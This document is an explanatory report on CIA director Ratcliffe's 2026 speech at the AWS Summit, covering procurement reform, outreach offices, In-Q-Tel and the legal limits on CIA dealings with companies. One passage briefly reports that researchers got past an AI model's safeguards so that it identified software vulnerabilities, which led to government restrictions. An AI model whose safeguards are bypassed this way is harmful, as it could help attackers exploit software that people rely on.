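# The CIA's cooperation with US technology companies, announced by John Ratcliffe in June 2026

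## What Ratcliffe announced at the AWS Summit

On 30 June 2026 John Ratcliffe, the director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gave a speech in Washington on how the agency buys and uses technology and how it deals with the American companies that make it. He spoke at the AWS Summit, a conference that Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), holds for the public sector. The free event ran from 29 June to 1 July at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center, according to Amazon, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright and the United Kingdom's chief technology officer, Sonia Patel, also spoke. Tulsi Gabbard spoke with AWS's Dave Levy at the 2025 summit as Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the official who oversees all the US intelligence agencies, and her office (ODNI) put the conversation online as *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025).

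Ratcliffe began his message to companies by admitting that the CIA "hasn't always been the easiest agency to work with" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He blamed the agency's security requirements and its badly coordinated approaches to individual firms, then described the changes he had made.

Ratcliffe called the first step better communication with industry, though he mostly described faster purchasing, with new rules (the Acquisition Framework) and a goal of completing most purchases within six months. The next step was an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which gives companies a single point of access to the agency. He then described the conversion of the Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems (DMS), which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. As part of that change, the agency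 is carrying out what he called a "data sprint" to standardise its data and make it easier to search and combine. He had also raised the Center for Cyber Intelligence (CCI), the unit for offensive cyber work, to the rank of a mission center. The last step was the widespread adoption of AI across the agency.

Ratcliffe named several companies but announced no joint programme, contract or list of partner firms. He praised SpaceX for landing rocket boosters, and said he had invited Elon Musk and leaders from Amazon, Google, Dell and other companies to the CIA early in his tenure. Insurance Journal (2026) noted that he named no new contractors. He also cited nearly 400 technology purchases in six months but did not identify the sellers.

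Ratcliffe also mentioned no companies when describing the operations he cited as proof that technology matters. He credited the CIA with the intelligence behind the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and behind the American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. He also described the search for a crewman of an F-15E fighter shot down over Iran on Good Friday 2026, which he called a "technology-enabled search that only CIA could pull off". These operations show why an intelligence chief would want better tools, but it is unclear from his accounts whether commercial products played any part in the results.

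The cooperation Ratcliffe described consists almost entirely of changes the CIA can make alone to its own rules, offices and habits, so that firms find it easier to sell to the agency. Nothing in the speech requires companies to do anything.

### The agency, its host and its director

The CIA collects foreign intelligence, mainly from human sources abroad, analyses it for the president and other senior officials, and carries out covert action when the president orders it. It is part of the US intelligence community, a group of agencies that also includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects government systems.

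A CIA directorate is a department for one type of work. The Directorate of Operations recruits and runs agents, the Directorate of Analysis writes assessments, the Directorate of Science and Technology builds technical means of collection, and the Directorate of Support handles logistics, staff and facilities. The digital directorate that Ratcliffe renamed is the fifth. A mission center brings together collectors, analysts and technical staff from these departments to work on one region or subject, such as counterterrorism. An officer can belong to a directorate by profession and work in a mission center by assignment. By making CCI a mission center, Ratcliffe gave cyber operations the same standing in the organisation as the CIA's work on a major region of the world.

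AWS rents out computing power, storage and software over a network, so customers need not buy and run their own machines. It also runs closed infrastructure for government that can hold classified data, and sells access to AI models. According to Insurance Journal, it was the first of the big AI developers to reach a deal with the CIA for secure cloud services. Ratcliffe was therefore speaking as a customer at a supplier's event, where AWS also offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. Amazon has an interest in how people remember the speech, though that does not make it untrue.

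Ratcliffe is a former federal prosecutor and Republican congressman from Texas who served as DNI in the last months of the first Trump administration. The Senate confirmed him as CIA director on 23 January 2025, and he took office that day, about seventeen months before the summit. He told the audience that his time as DNI had convinced him the CIA was "being underutilized" because its culture put process ahead of speed. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* presents the speech as a progress report on his promise at his confirmation to make the agency less averse to risk in the face of foreign competitors, especially China.

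Other US officials have also argued for adopting AI faster. Brandon Williams, who runs the National Nuclear Security Administration, told the same summit that agencies cannot rely on traditional purchasing timelines if they want to benefit from AI, according to GovCIO's *5 Takeaways from AWS Summit 2026*. Insurance Journal said Ratcliffe's speech echoed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who in January announced organisational changes to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It also found the speech broadly in line with a memo from President Donald Trump that urges defence and national security agencies to adopt a variety of AI providers quickly and to seek assurances that no supplier will cut off their access. The call for assurances stemmed from a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, in which the Pentagon declared the company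 a supply-chain risk. Ratcliffe did not address the dispute in his prepared text.

### The script and the speech

The CIA posted the text of the speech on 16 July, more than two weeks after the event, and labelled it "as prepared for delivery". The press quoted the speech as Ratcliffe gave it, with small differences in wording that don't change the substance. In the posted text, advances in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology are "rewriting the reality of conflict"; on stage he added "and asymmetric warfare", which both GovCIO and FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* quoted. The prepared line "only people can decide which path to follow" appears in Insurance Journal's report as "only people can decide which is the right way to go".

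Three others could mislead a reader who has only one version:

- **The named companies.** FedScoop reported that the Office of Corporate Partnerships had already begun to engage with companies like SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell. In the script these firms appear just after the passage on the office, but as companies whose leaders Ratcliffe had invited to the CIA early in his tenure. Insurance Journal understood the spoken version in that way too. FedScoop may have run two neighbouring passages together, or Ratcliffe may have added a remark.
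- **The cloud credits.** In Amazon's account Ratcliffe confirmed that the CIA would use the new credits to "dramatically strengthen the backbone of its entire IT architecture". The script contains an almost identical phrase, but there it describes the Directorate of Mission Systems, and the credits do not come up at all. FedScoop attributed the CIA's plan to use them to Amazon, not to Ratcliffe. He may well have said something of the kind on stage, yet neither FedScoop, The Record nor Insurance Journal quotes him doing so.
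- **The dates.** The Record has Ratcliffe placing the changes to the digital directorate and to CCI in the previous year. In the script he calls the first of them recent and gives no date for the second. On The Record's version, a good part of what he presented in June 2026 was already in place.

The script is the better guide to the order and logic of the speech because it is complete. Claims that rest on only one account of the speech as delivered deserve more caution.

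Ratcliffe had spoken in public as director before the AWS Summit, although Amazon called his address there his "first public remarks in office". In March 2025, two months into the job, he testified in open session at the Senate and House intelligence committees' annual hearings on worldwide threats. A Reuters picture in Enikos' *CIA* (2026), a Greek news report, also shows him at a White House press conference on 6 April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA* (2026) calls the address his "first major public speech as director", which is much better supported. It is the only speech by Ratcliffe listed in the CIA's *News and Stories*, and the entries before it date from September 2024, under his predecessor William Burns. Ratcliffe himself claimed only that he does not speak in public very often.

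### Washington and the AI companies in June 2026

Four weeks before the speech, on 2 June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Several AI companies had planned to send executives to a signing on 21 May, but it did not take place. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, and he later signed the order without ceremony, PBS News reported. Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days with a new model before its release, and the final version cut this to "up to" 30, according to FedScoop's *The CIA wants to turbocharge commercial tech buying*. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to help decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose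 AI models of their day. The developer of a covered model may then let the government use it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. It assigns work to the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, among others, but does not name the CIA.

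Ten days later, on 12 June, the government nevertheless used export controls to order Anthropic to bar every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but trained a new filter anyway. On 26 June the government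 let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, the day Ratcliffe spoke at Amazon's summit, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the relaxation, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, but objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Fortune (2026) noted that the company described this limit as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. The limit lasted about two weeks. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was ending and that general release would follow that Thursday, and quoted a White House official who denied that the company had needed anyone's permission.

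### "Digital nuclear weapons"

According to DW, these interventions were driven by the worry that the newest models are good at finding software flaws that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit. Ratcliffe's prepared text did not mention the order, the restrictions, Anthropic or OpenAI, but the most quoted sentence of his speech concerns the same class of models. He said that he had discussed the impact of frontier models with many of the president's national security and economic advisers, and that neither he nor they thought it would be "misplaced to refer to their capabilities as akin to digital nuclear weapons". AFP quoted the spoken version, which has nearly the same wording, in Digital Journal's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026).

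Ratcliffe's wording was more guarded than the headlines. He used a double negative and a reported conversation to compare the capabilities of frontier models to nuclear weapons, and did not say which capabilities he meant. Insurance Journal joined two of his phrases, so that "rewriting the reality of conflict" described the "digital nuclear weapons" themselves. In the script, the phrase about conflict comes much earlier and refers to AI, quantum computing and biotechnology together.

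Ratcliffe made the comparison to nuclear weapons while discussing the CIA's own adoption of AI. Within a few sentences he said that the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" and would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct". He treated the technology's danger as a reason to acquire it quickly, whereas people who liken a technology to nuclear weapons usually want to restrict it. His one qualification was that humans would still make the choices, but he did not specify which decisions he would not leave to software.

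Enikos reported on 7 December 2026 that Ratcliffe had again called advanced AI systems "digital nuclear weapons" and had warned that the technological contest between the United States and China would settle the global balance of power. The report does not name the occasion, but it was almost certainly the Reagan National Defense Forum in Simi Valley, California. A photograph in Asharq Al-Awsat's *CIA Chief Says Russia Won't End Ukraine War this Winter* (2026) places him there on 5 December. PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026) still described the long interview he gave that day as "rare".

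## How companies reach the CIA

Ratcliffe conceded two faults, heavy security requirements and uncoordinated outreach, which probably hurt different companies. The security requirements mostly keep newcomers out, while poor coordination is more of a nuisance for large firms, which several parts of the agency may approach separately about the same thing. Ratcliffe gave no examples of either fault, though he told the audience that many of them could "attest to this firsthand".

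Secrecy makes it hard for new companies to work with the CIA. Its officers can discuss classified needs only with people who hold security clearances, and only in rooms that meet government standards against eavesdropping, known as sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). A start-up usually has neither, and it needs a government sponsor to get them. Defense One's *US intelligence agencies seek closer partnerships with private sector* reports that in 2024 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said officials were writing guidance to help agencies sponsor SCIFs for contractors and training a team to downgrade classified information so that companies could see it. Juliane Gallina, who then ran the CIA's digital directorate, told contractors in April 2025 that she was pushing the agency to be more open about what it needs, according to GovConWire's *CIA's DDI Pursuing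 Better Relationship With GovCons* (2025). The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, found that start-ups with useful products had routinely walked away because the contracting process was so slow and opaque.

### The Office of Corporate Partnerships

Ratcliffe's prepared text has two sentences on the office meant to fix this. He said it provides "a more structured approach" to private-sector innovation and gives companies "a single point of access". He spoke of it as already established, so it existed by 30 June 2026. He did not say when it opened, who runs it, how many people work there or which part of the agency it belongs to. *CIA Director John Ratcliffe Reports on Milestones in Tech Procurement Reform* (Bennet, 2026) calls it a new branch but gives no further details.

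The Office of Corporate Partnerships may be quite small. In July 2026 the CIA's official biography of Ratcliffe credited him with new organisations "such as" the Directorate of Mission Systems, the Mission Center for Cyber Intelligence and a mission center for the Americas and counternarcotics, but did not mention the office. The list may be incomplete, but an office that reported directly to the director would have been an obvious one to include.

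Gallina had already set up a team called Digital Futures to meet vendors that had no relationship with the CIA and direct them to the right people. GovConWire reported that the team brought more than 350 new vendors into the agency's purchasing system in 2024, though this did not guarantee any of them a contract. Haines's office had also created an Office of Partnership Engagement for the whole intelligence community. Ratcliffe described an office that would serve the entire CIA, whereas Digital Futures belonged to one directorate.

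### The director's guests

FedScoop reported that the office had begun to engage with SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell. If that is right, it is the only public fact about the office's work. But in the prepared text, Ratcliffe described the invitations as his own, saying "I invited Elon Musk to CIA" and that he "did the same" with leaders from the other companies.

Musk visited CIA headquarters on 31 March 2025 to discuss government efficiency, the CIA's director of public affairs, Liz Lyons, told Axios (*Elon Musk visited the CIA to discuss DOGE measures*, 2025). He was then a senior adviser to Trump and the face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting project. Musk described what DOGE had learned at other departments, and Ratcliffe, his deputy Michael Ellis and a group of senior career officials discussed how the CIA could apply it. An unnamed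 source said technology also came up. At the summit, Ratcliffe instead cited the visit as an example of drawing on private innovation, straight after praising SpaceX's rockets.

Ratcliffe described the visit in much the same way at the time. In a post quoted in a Fox News report carried by KPNW, an American radio station, he thanked Musk for discussing "his ideas and progress so far in making our government more efficient". Fox reported that the visit was on Tuesday, while Axios said Monday. For Amazon, Google and Dell, Ratcliffe named no individuals and gave no dates. He said only that he had invited their leaders, though he clearly implied that they came.

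### The other doors

Companies had several ways to approach the CIA before the new office existed, and they still have them.

Digital Gateway is the outreach team of the Directorate of Mission Systems. It runs DMS Connect, a yearly event where companies hear about the directorate's needs and upcoming contracts, and the Industry Catalyst Series, an unclassified event for firms that do not usually sell to the government. It also manages the Commercial Launchpad, which CIA's *Digital Gateway* describes as the agency's first "commercial solutions opening". In such a competition, the agency publishes a problem, companies propose commercial technology that might solve it, and the winners build a prototype under an "other transaction" agreement, a contract exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Gallina said the CIA first used such agreements in the autumn of 2024 and had awarded five by the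 following April.

Parts of Digital Gateway look like older programmes under a new name. In February 2026 CIA's *Strategic Vendor Management*, the page of an earlier outreach team, still had a notice telling companies to "stay tuned" for events in 2025. By September Digital Gateway was using that team's mission statement almost word for word. DMS Connect closely resembles DDI Imagine, which Gallina's directorate held twice a year for up to 120 industry partners. If DMS Connect is its successor, companies now get one such briefing a year instead of two.

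The Office of the Procurement Executive handles contracts. It posts opportunities and event notices on an unclassified website, the Acquisition Lifecycle Management Vendor Portal, where companies can register. The CIA was already calling the portal "industry's access point" for acquisition information before Ratcliffe's speech. The office's Industry Day and its Industry Partner Exchange, a forum with the officers who carry out contracts, are for vendors the agency has already cleared to do business with it.

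CIA Labs suits companies and universities that want to do research with the agency but have no finished product to sell. It is a federal laboratory whose fields include AI, biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and advanced materials. A company can propose a cooperative research and development agreement, under which it and the CIA share staff, equipment and results. Federal laboratories cannot pay their partners under such agreements, so a start-up gains expertise and access but no income. The CIA asks applicants to name a lead researcher and write one or two paragraphs on the work, the tasks and the benefits to each side.

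Anyone else can use a web form. The CIA advises companies to enter the keyword "private-sector" to speed up handling, and gives each submission a reference number. It promises an answer within 45 days only "if we have interest", so a company it turns down may hear nothing.

On 8 September 2026, ten weeks after the speech, CIA's *Technology Collaboration* encouraged companies to "explore the multiple avenues" for working with the agency. It listed CIA Labs, Digital Gateway, the procurement office and the web form, along with three outside partners: In-Q-Tel, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. It did not list the Office of Corporate Partnerships. Digital Gateway's page did not mention that office on 2 December either, although the CIA had by then updated the page to show the new directorate.

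A company looking for the single point of access in Ratcliffe's speech would therefore have found at least four points of entry within the agency, but not the one he described. The office may already be operating without a web page, since the CIA is slow to update its website, as the outdated 2025 events show. Its job may also be narrower than the phrase suggests. An office that tracks which CIA departments are talking to Google, and gives Google one person to call, would address the coordination problem without advertising to start-ups. That would fit the name, but Ratcliffe did not explain the office that way.

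### In-Q-Tel

The best-known route for start-ups is In-Q-Tel, a non-profit outside the CIA. George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, announced the plan for it in May 1998, to bring commercial information technology into the agency faster than the agency could alone. The CIA set it up the next year. In-Q-Tel is legally independent, but a charter and a yearly contract with the CIA govern the relationship, according to the Wikipedia article *In-Q-Tel*.

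In-Q-Tel looks for companies whose products could meet a need of its government partners, examines the technology and the business, and then offers one of two deals. In a technology development agreement, it typically invests $500,000 to $3 million, and the company adapts and licenses its product for national security use. An equity-only investment is smaller, usually $250,000 to $500,000, and gives In-Q-Tel an early look at a technology that agencies may want later. According to In-Q-Tel's *our history*, the firm takes a small stake and becomes a board observer in both cases. Board observers can generally attend meetings but not vote. In-Q-Tel often invests alongside venture capital firms, so private investors bear part of the development cost.

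These are small sums for a technology company, and the introduction to government users is often worth more than the cash. After In-Q-Tel invests, the CIA or any other agency that likes the adapted product must still buy it, approve it for its own networks and find the money to keep using it.

By April 2026, In-Q-Tel (2026) counted more than 850 investments, over 725 of them in the United States and most of the rest in allied countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The firm says it has never invested in a Chinese or Russian company. Outsiders cannot check the whole portfolio because some of it is secret. The Washington Post reported in 2016 that more than 100 of In-Q-Tel's investments were undisclosed. In-Q-Tel also works for agencies other than the CIA. It has more than a dozen US government partners, including the NSA, the FBI and several military commands, and it also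 serves British and Australian intelligence.

In-Q-Tel changed its strategy this year. Chief executive Steve Bowsher told Axios that it would make fewer and larger investments, in areas such as autonomous systems, military supply in contested territory and critical infrastructure (*In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage*, 2026). About a dozen of its roughly 180 staff left or lost their jobs as a result. Start-ups in the favoured fields may now get more support, but others are less likely to get any than they were in 2025.

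### A start-up and a cloud company

The mapping company Keyhole illustrates how the start-up route can work, although its customer was not the CIA. In 2003 it was trying to build a tool for the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, the Pentagon body that then produced maps and analysed satellite pictures. In-Q-Tel invested, and says the agency was using Keyhole's software to support American troops in Iraq within weeks. Two years later, after an acquisition, the technology reached the public as Google Earth (Fortune, 2025). In-Q-Tel likes to tell such stories, but Keyhole was unusually lucky to have a nearly finished product, a customer in mind and a war that made the need urgent.

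A similar company today could pitch to In-Q-Tel, go to an Industry Catalyst event, compete in the Commercial Launchpad or fill in the web form. If it won a prototype project, it would still face a security review before its software could run on CIA systems. A single office could save the company a good deal of time by telling it which route to try first, as Digital Futures was already doing in 2024.

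AWS shows how a large cloud company can reach the CIA. The CIA began building its Commercial Cloud Enterprise, a large programme for data storage, computing and analysis, in 2019, according to Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026). AWS already holds a contract that the intelligence agencies can use, so it does not need the web form or In-Q-Tel's money. Its staff can follow the vendor portal, attend events for cleared vendors and talk to the officers who use its services, and its leaders can meet the director. AWS could benefit from more consistent communication across the CIA. In February Ellis said the agency was forming partnerships with companies "from startups to industry leaders", as Washington Technology reported, but the two groups need quite different things from a contact office.

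### The Pentagon joins through In-Q-Tel

On 2 October 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced an agreement between the CIA, In-Q-Tel and the office of Michael Dodd, the Assistant Secretary of War for Critical Technologies. In-Q-Tel will scout for companies and vet their technology in six fields: applied AI, biomanufacturing, logistics under attack, quantum technology and battlefield information, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and hypersonic weapons. The Pentagon will find funding for the technology that passes and military units willing to adopt it.

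Dodd wants "validated commercial prototypes" to leave the lab within 12 months for field evaluations with the combatant commands, which run US military operations around the world. Pilot programmes were to start within weeks, according to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026), which carries the department's announcement. Outsiders may be able to check whether prototypes meet the 12-month deadline, but Dodd did not say how many would count as success, and the announcement gives no budget.

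It also doesn't explain the CIA's part. The CIA is most likely involved because In-Q-Tel works under a contract with it, and other agencies join through that relationship. The Army's weapons research centre in New Jersey likewise signed with both the CIA and In-Q-Tel, according to the U.S. Army's *Armaments Center partners with IQT to boost national security innovation*. Fortune (2015) reported a one-year pilot that the Pentagon ran with In-Q-Tel to put small amounts of money into start-ups. The October agreement extends this existing arrangement to more technologies and gives it a deadline. The Office of Corporate Partnerships has no stated role in the agreement.

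### What the law allows

Congress created the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947 and denied it police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers and any internal security function. Lawmakers did not want one agency to spy abroad and police Americans at home. Of these limits, the lack of subpoena power matters most to companies, because it means the CIA cannot itself order a firm to hand over data, software or staff. The CIA still describes itself as "not a law enforcement organization", though it works with law enforcement agencies.

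Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the more detailed rules. It lets intelligence agencies sign contracts with American companies and keep their involvement secret where an authorised intelligence purpose requires it. Contracts with universities need the consent of appropriate university officials. The order forbids the CIA to conduct electronic surveillance inside the United States, with narrow exceptions such as testing equipment. The agency may not gather foreign intelligence at home to learn about Americans' domestic activities, and it may collect, keep and share information about "United States persons" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Most companies incorporated in the United States are "United States persons", so these rules protect the firms as well as their customers.

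Everything Ratcliffe described is therefore voluntary for the companies, at least until they sign a contract. By contrast, the FBI and the NSA can compel communications providers to hand over data on foreign targets abroad, as Defense One noted, and the CIA has been able to search some of that material. A company with large government contracts may find it awkward to refuse a CIA request, even though the agency has no legal means of punishing the company.

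Civil-liberties advocates worry instead that a company cooperating voluntarily can share information about customers who never agreed to it. Charlie Savage reported in The New York Times in November 2013 that the CIA was paying AT&T more than $10 million a year to search its call records for links to terrorism suspects overseas. AT&T did this under a contract, without a court order or subpoena. When one end of a call was in the United States, the company masked part of the American's number, but the CIA could pass the case to the FBI, which could demand the rest. The CIA would not confirm the arrangement, but its spokesman said the agency's collection was lawful and subject to extensive oversight.

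The argument returned in February 2022, when Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich published a declassified letter about a CIA programme that collected data in bulk under Executive Order 12333. They objected that it operated outside the laws that Congress and the public believed governed such collection, and without the court oversight those laws provide. The agency's privacy and civil liberties officer, Kristi Scott, replied that the CIA took its duty to protect Americans' privacy very seriously and followed US law, the executive order and the attorney general's guidelines. Her reply addressed whether the CIA had broken the law, but the senators' complaint was that the rules allowed too much.

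Ratcliffe has also faced criticism for his own ties to the industry. The Intercept's *Democrats Are Worried About John Ratcliffe's Role in the 2020 Election* (2025) drew attention to his paid work on AI between his two government posts, when AI companies were seeking large federal contracts. His prepared text for the summit did not mention privacy, and he did not say whether the Office of Corporate Partnerships would only help companies sell to the CIA or would also ask them for data.

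## How the CIA buys technology faster

Once a company finds the right person at the CIA, the agency still has to vet the company, sign a contract and make sure the product is safe to run on classified networks before officers can use it. Ratcliffe told the summit that this often used to take three years or more, and that he wants most purchases finished within six months.

### The old route

Suppose a mission center wants software to search and translate captured documents. Its officers first write a requirement stating what the tool must do, who will use it and which networks it must run on. They also have to find funding for it.

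The agency then vets possible suppliers. It needs to know who owns and finances a firm, where its engineers work and how well it has performed on earlier contracts. A start-up with a foreign investor can stall at this stage before anyone has looked at its product.

Most government departments advertise what they want to buy, but the CIA often cannot. CIA's *Competition Requirements* (2017), a released set of contracting rules from 2004 to 2008, says the agency's procurement chief had decided that publicising every contract could expose sources, methods and operations. Contracting officers therefore approached as many suitable firms as was practical. They were also supposed to look at firms without security clearances and consider whether to clear them. An officer who wanted to buy from a single firm had to justify it in writing and could need several approvals. Larger sums needed approval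 from more senior officials, and above $3 million, or $5 million for commercial products, the agency's lawyers had to review the justification before anyone could invite an offer. The CIA may have changed these thresholds since.

After the contract is signed, technical staff assess the software's security. They check who can log in, what the program records, which outside code it contains and whether it tries to connect to the company's servers. Commercial software often needs an internet connection for updates and licence checks, which a classified network does not have, so the company may have to rebuild part of the product and submit it again. Finally, a senior official weighs the remaining weaknesses and decides whether to grant an authority to operate, the formal approval required to run a product on the agency's systems.

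Ratcliffe said the CIA took up to 24 months on average to acquire technology "at the enterprise level", and at least nine more to assess its security. He said the whole process often took longer than those 33 months. "Enterprise level" normally means systems for the whole organisation, which are the slowest to buy, so a small tool for one team may have taken much less time. He described the security assessment as coming after the acquisition, so the CIA could own a product for nine months or more before anyone was allowed to use it.

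These delays are especially harmful with AI. If the CIA had set out to buy an Anthropic model on 30 September 2023, 33 months before the speech, the best one available would have been Claude 2, released that July. Anthropic then released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 4 in May 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model would have been three generations behind when the CIA began using it on the day of the speech, even without counting intermediate releases such as Claude 3.5. If the CIA had instead begun a six-month purchase at the end of December 2025, it would have chosen Claude Opus 4.5 and been one generation behind.

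An agency can avoid part of this problem by buying access to a supplier's current models instead of one particular version. It still has to decide how much checking each new version needs, and such a contract won't help much if every update goes through a nine-month assessment.

### The Acquisition Framework

Ratcliffe's answer is the Acquisition Framework, a set of rules for purchasing commercial technology that the CIA (2026) announced in a short press release on 9 February. The release did not include the rules. The CIA promised to reduce the time between defining a requirement and receiving "operating authority", but set no target in months.

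Justin Doubleday of Federal News Network described the two main changes in The Federal Drive with Terry Gerton's *CIA emphasizes speed under new acquisition framework* (2026). The agency will vet vendors centrally for security and performance and share the results internally, so a firm approved by one part of the CIA should not have to be vetted again by another. It is also streamlining the cybersecurity reviews that lead to an authority to operate. If this works, it could save more time than any reform of contracting, since the security assessment alone took at least nine months and the CIA now aims to complete a whole purchase in six.

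The framework also includes ways to bring in prototypes quickly and modernise the agency's core systems. Ratcliffe said in June that the CIA was "delegating authority to the lowest possible level", so that the people closest to a problem make the decisions. Bennet reported that Ratcliffe also credited central vetting with helping to speed up purchases, though this is not in Ratcliffe's prepared text.

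Efstathia Fragogiannis, who joined the CIA as its procurement chief in November 2025, is in charge of this work. She was previously director of contracts and senior procurement executive at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to Executive Gov. DARPA often pays for things that do not exist yet, so its contracting staff cannot specify a finished product and ask for the lowest price. Fragogiannis and two colleagues discussed how to adapt contracts to that kind of work in *Acquisition Awesomeness* (2024), a DARPA podcast episode. She gave her first interview as the CIA's procurement chief on a FedScoop podcast in June 2026.

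A CIA official told the news site Nextgov/FCW that the framework was a response to slow government purchasing, which had been recognised as an obstacle for years, and that competition with China had made the change more urgent. The agency had tried to speed up purchasing before. In May 2021 Margaret Augustine, then its procurement chief, told the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an industry group, that she wanted to streamline purchases "at the speed of mission" (INSA, *Innovative Changes Enhancing CIA Acquisition*, 2021). Ratcliffe used the same phrase in 2026. If his figures are right, the process still took about three years before he took office, even after Augustine's reforms.

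### The "unique authorities"

The CIA said the framework would help it use its "unique authorities", but did not name them. The main ones date from the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, whose current text appears in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

Section 8, the most sweeping section of the act, lets the CIA spend its money without regard to the laws and regulations that govern other federal spending. For purposes "of a confidential, extraordinary, or emergency nature", a certificate signed by the director for the amount is a sufficient receipt. The older contracting rules cited section 8 as the CIA's authority to invite only a limited number of firms to bid.

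Section 3, which covers ordinary contracts, gives the CIA many of the purchasing powers that the armed forces have under Title 10 of the US Code, including powers over competition, types of contract and advance payments. The director, the deputy director and the agency's executive can delegate most of these decisions to any CIA officer, but not those under the main provisions on competition, such as whether to buy without competition. This limit on how much authority Ratcliffe can delegate may matter little in practice, because the law allows one decision to cover a whole class of purchases and the CIA can also use section 8. Some decisions also require written findings, which the agency must keep for at least six years.

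Other intelligence agencies, unlike the CIA, need permission from the director of national intelligence to use some of these powers. The director may grant it when the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, pays for more than half of an acquisition. The head of the agency must first explain in writing why its normal powers are not enough, and the permission usually lasts no more than three years. The director of national intelligence can use most of the CIA's purchasing powers, but not the CIA director's certificate.

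For prototypes, the CIA's Commercial Launchpad uses a separate legal route called an "other transaction" agreement. The CIA and other intelligence agencies can use these agreements for research and prototypes, generally up to $75 million each. If a prototype succeeds, the agency can move to a production contract, but govinfo lists several extra conditions. The agency must have consulted the people who will use the product and must document a survey of comparable products on the market. If the product is software, the company must supply the newest commercial version that meets the security requirements. This would keep the CIA from being left with outdated AI models, provided its security reviews kept pace with new releases.

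Ratcliffe could make all these changes under existing law. Counsel Stack's *Procurement authorities* shows that the latest amendment to section 3, on 18 December 2025, only corrected a cross-reference. The CIA already had some of the broadest purchasing powers in the US government when its purchases were taking three years, so the delay must have come largely from its own rules, security reviews and habits. A director can therefore change the process easily, and a successor can reverse the changes just as easily.

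### Nearly 400 purchases in six months

As his main evidence of success, Ratcliffe said the CIA had made "nearly 400 acquisitions in just 6 months", and that this would previously have taken several years. If "several years" means three, the CIA is now buying six times as fast. But he gave no earlier figure for comparison, and he did not give the value of the purchases, their size or the types of product. Renewing a software licence and buying a new database for the whole agency could each count as one acquisition.

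The framework cannot explain all 400 purchases. It had been public for 141 days, less than five months, when Ratcliffe spoke. If his six months ran from January to June and the purchases were spread evenly, the agency completed about 90 of them before the framework was announced. Fragogiannis was already in her job, so she may have begun changing the rules before February. Many of the 400 also probably started under the old process, unless they were small. A large purchase begun in February would have had to beat the new six-month goal to be finished by the end of June.

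The number of purchases does not show how long each one took. The CIA could have completed 400 in six months even if every one had been under way for three years. Clearing a backlog is useful and would produce a burst of completions, but it does not prove that the next purchase will be quick.

The claims about time are harder to reconcile. On 30 June Ratcliffe said the CIA was "moving towards our goal of completing most acquisitions within six months". About two months later, Fragogiannis told an intelligence conference that since she joined the agency it had cut its average acquisition time from between two and three years to six months, according to GovCIO Media's *IC Agencies ‘Operate in the Gray’ to Accelerate Acquisition*. She attributed this partly to fewer reviews and partly to encouraging staff to look for steps they could simplify. A few very slow purchases usually pull an average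 up, so an average of six months would normally mean that most purchases take less. If her figure was right, the CIA had probably already met Ratcliffe's goal.

Both officials may be right, because they may have been describing different periods. In February the agency measured the time from the requirement to the authority to operate. Ratcliffe's June goal was for "acquisitions", a word he had just used for the stage before the security assessment. Fragogiannis's baseline of two to three years could refer to either period. If the six months end when the CIA signs a contract, an officer may still have to wait most of a year to use the product.

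The average also depends on which purchases are counted. Fragogiannis had been at the CIA for about nine months, so any purchase that began and ended in her time took about nine months at most. Suppose ten purchases began in December 2025. Six ended by late August, after an average of six months, and the other four will take two years each. An official who averaged the finished purchases in August would correctly report six months, but the average for all ten will be about 13 months.

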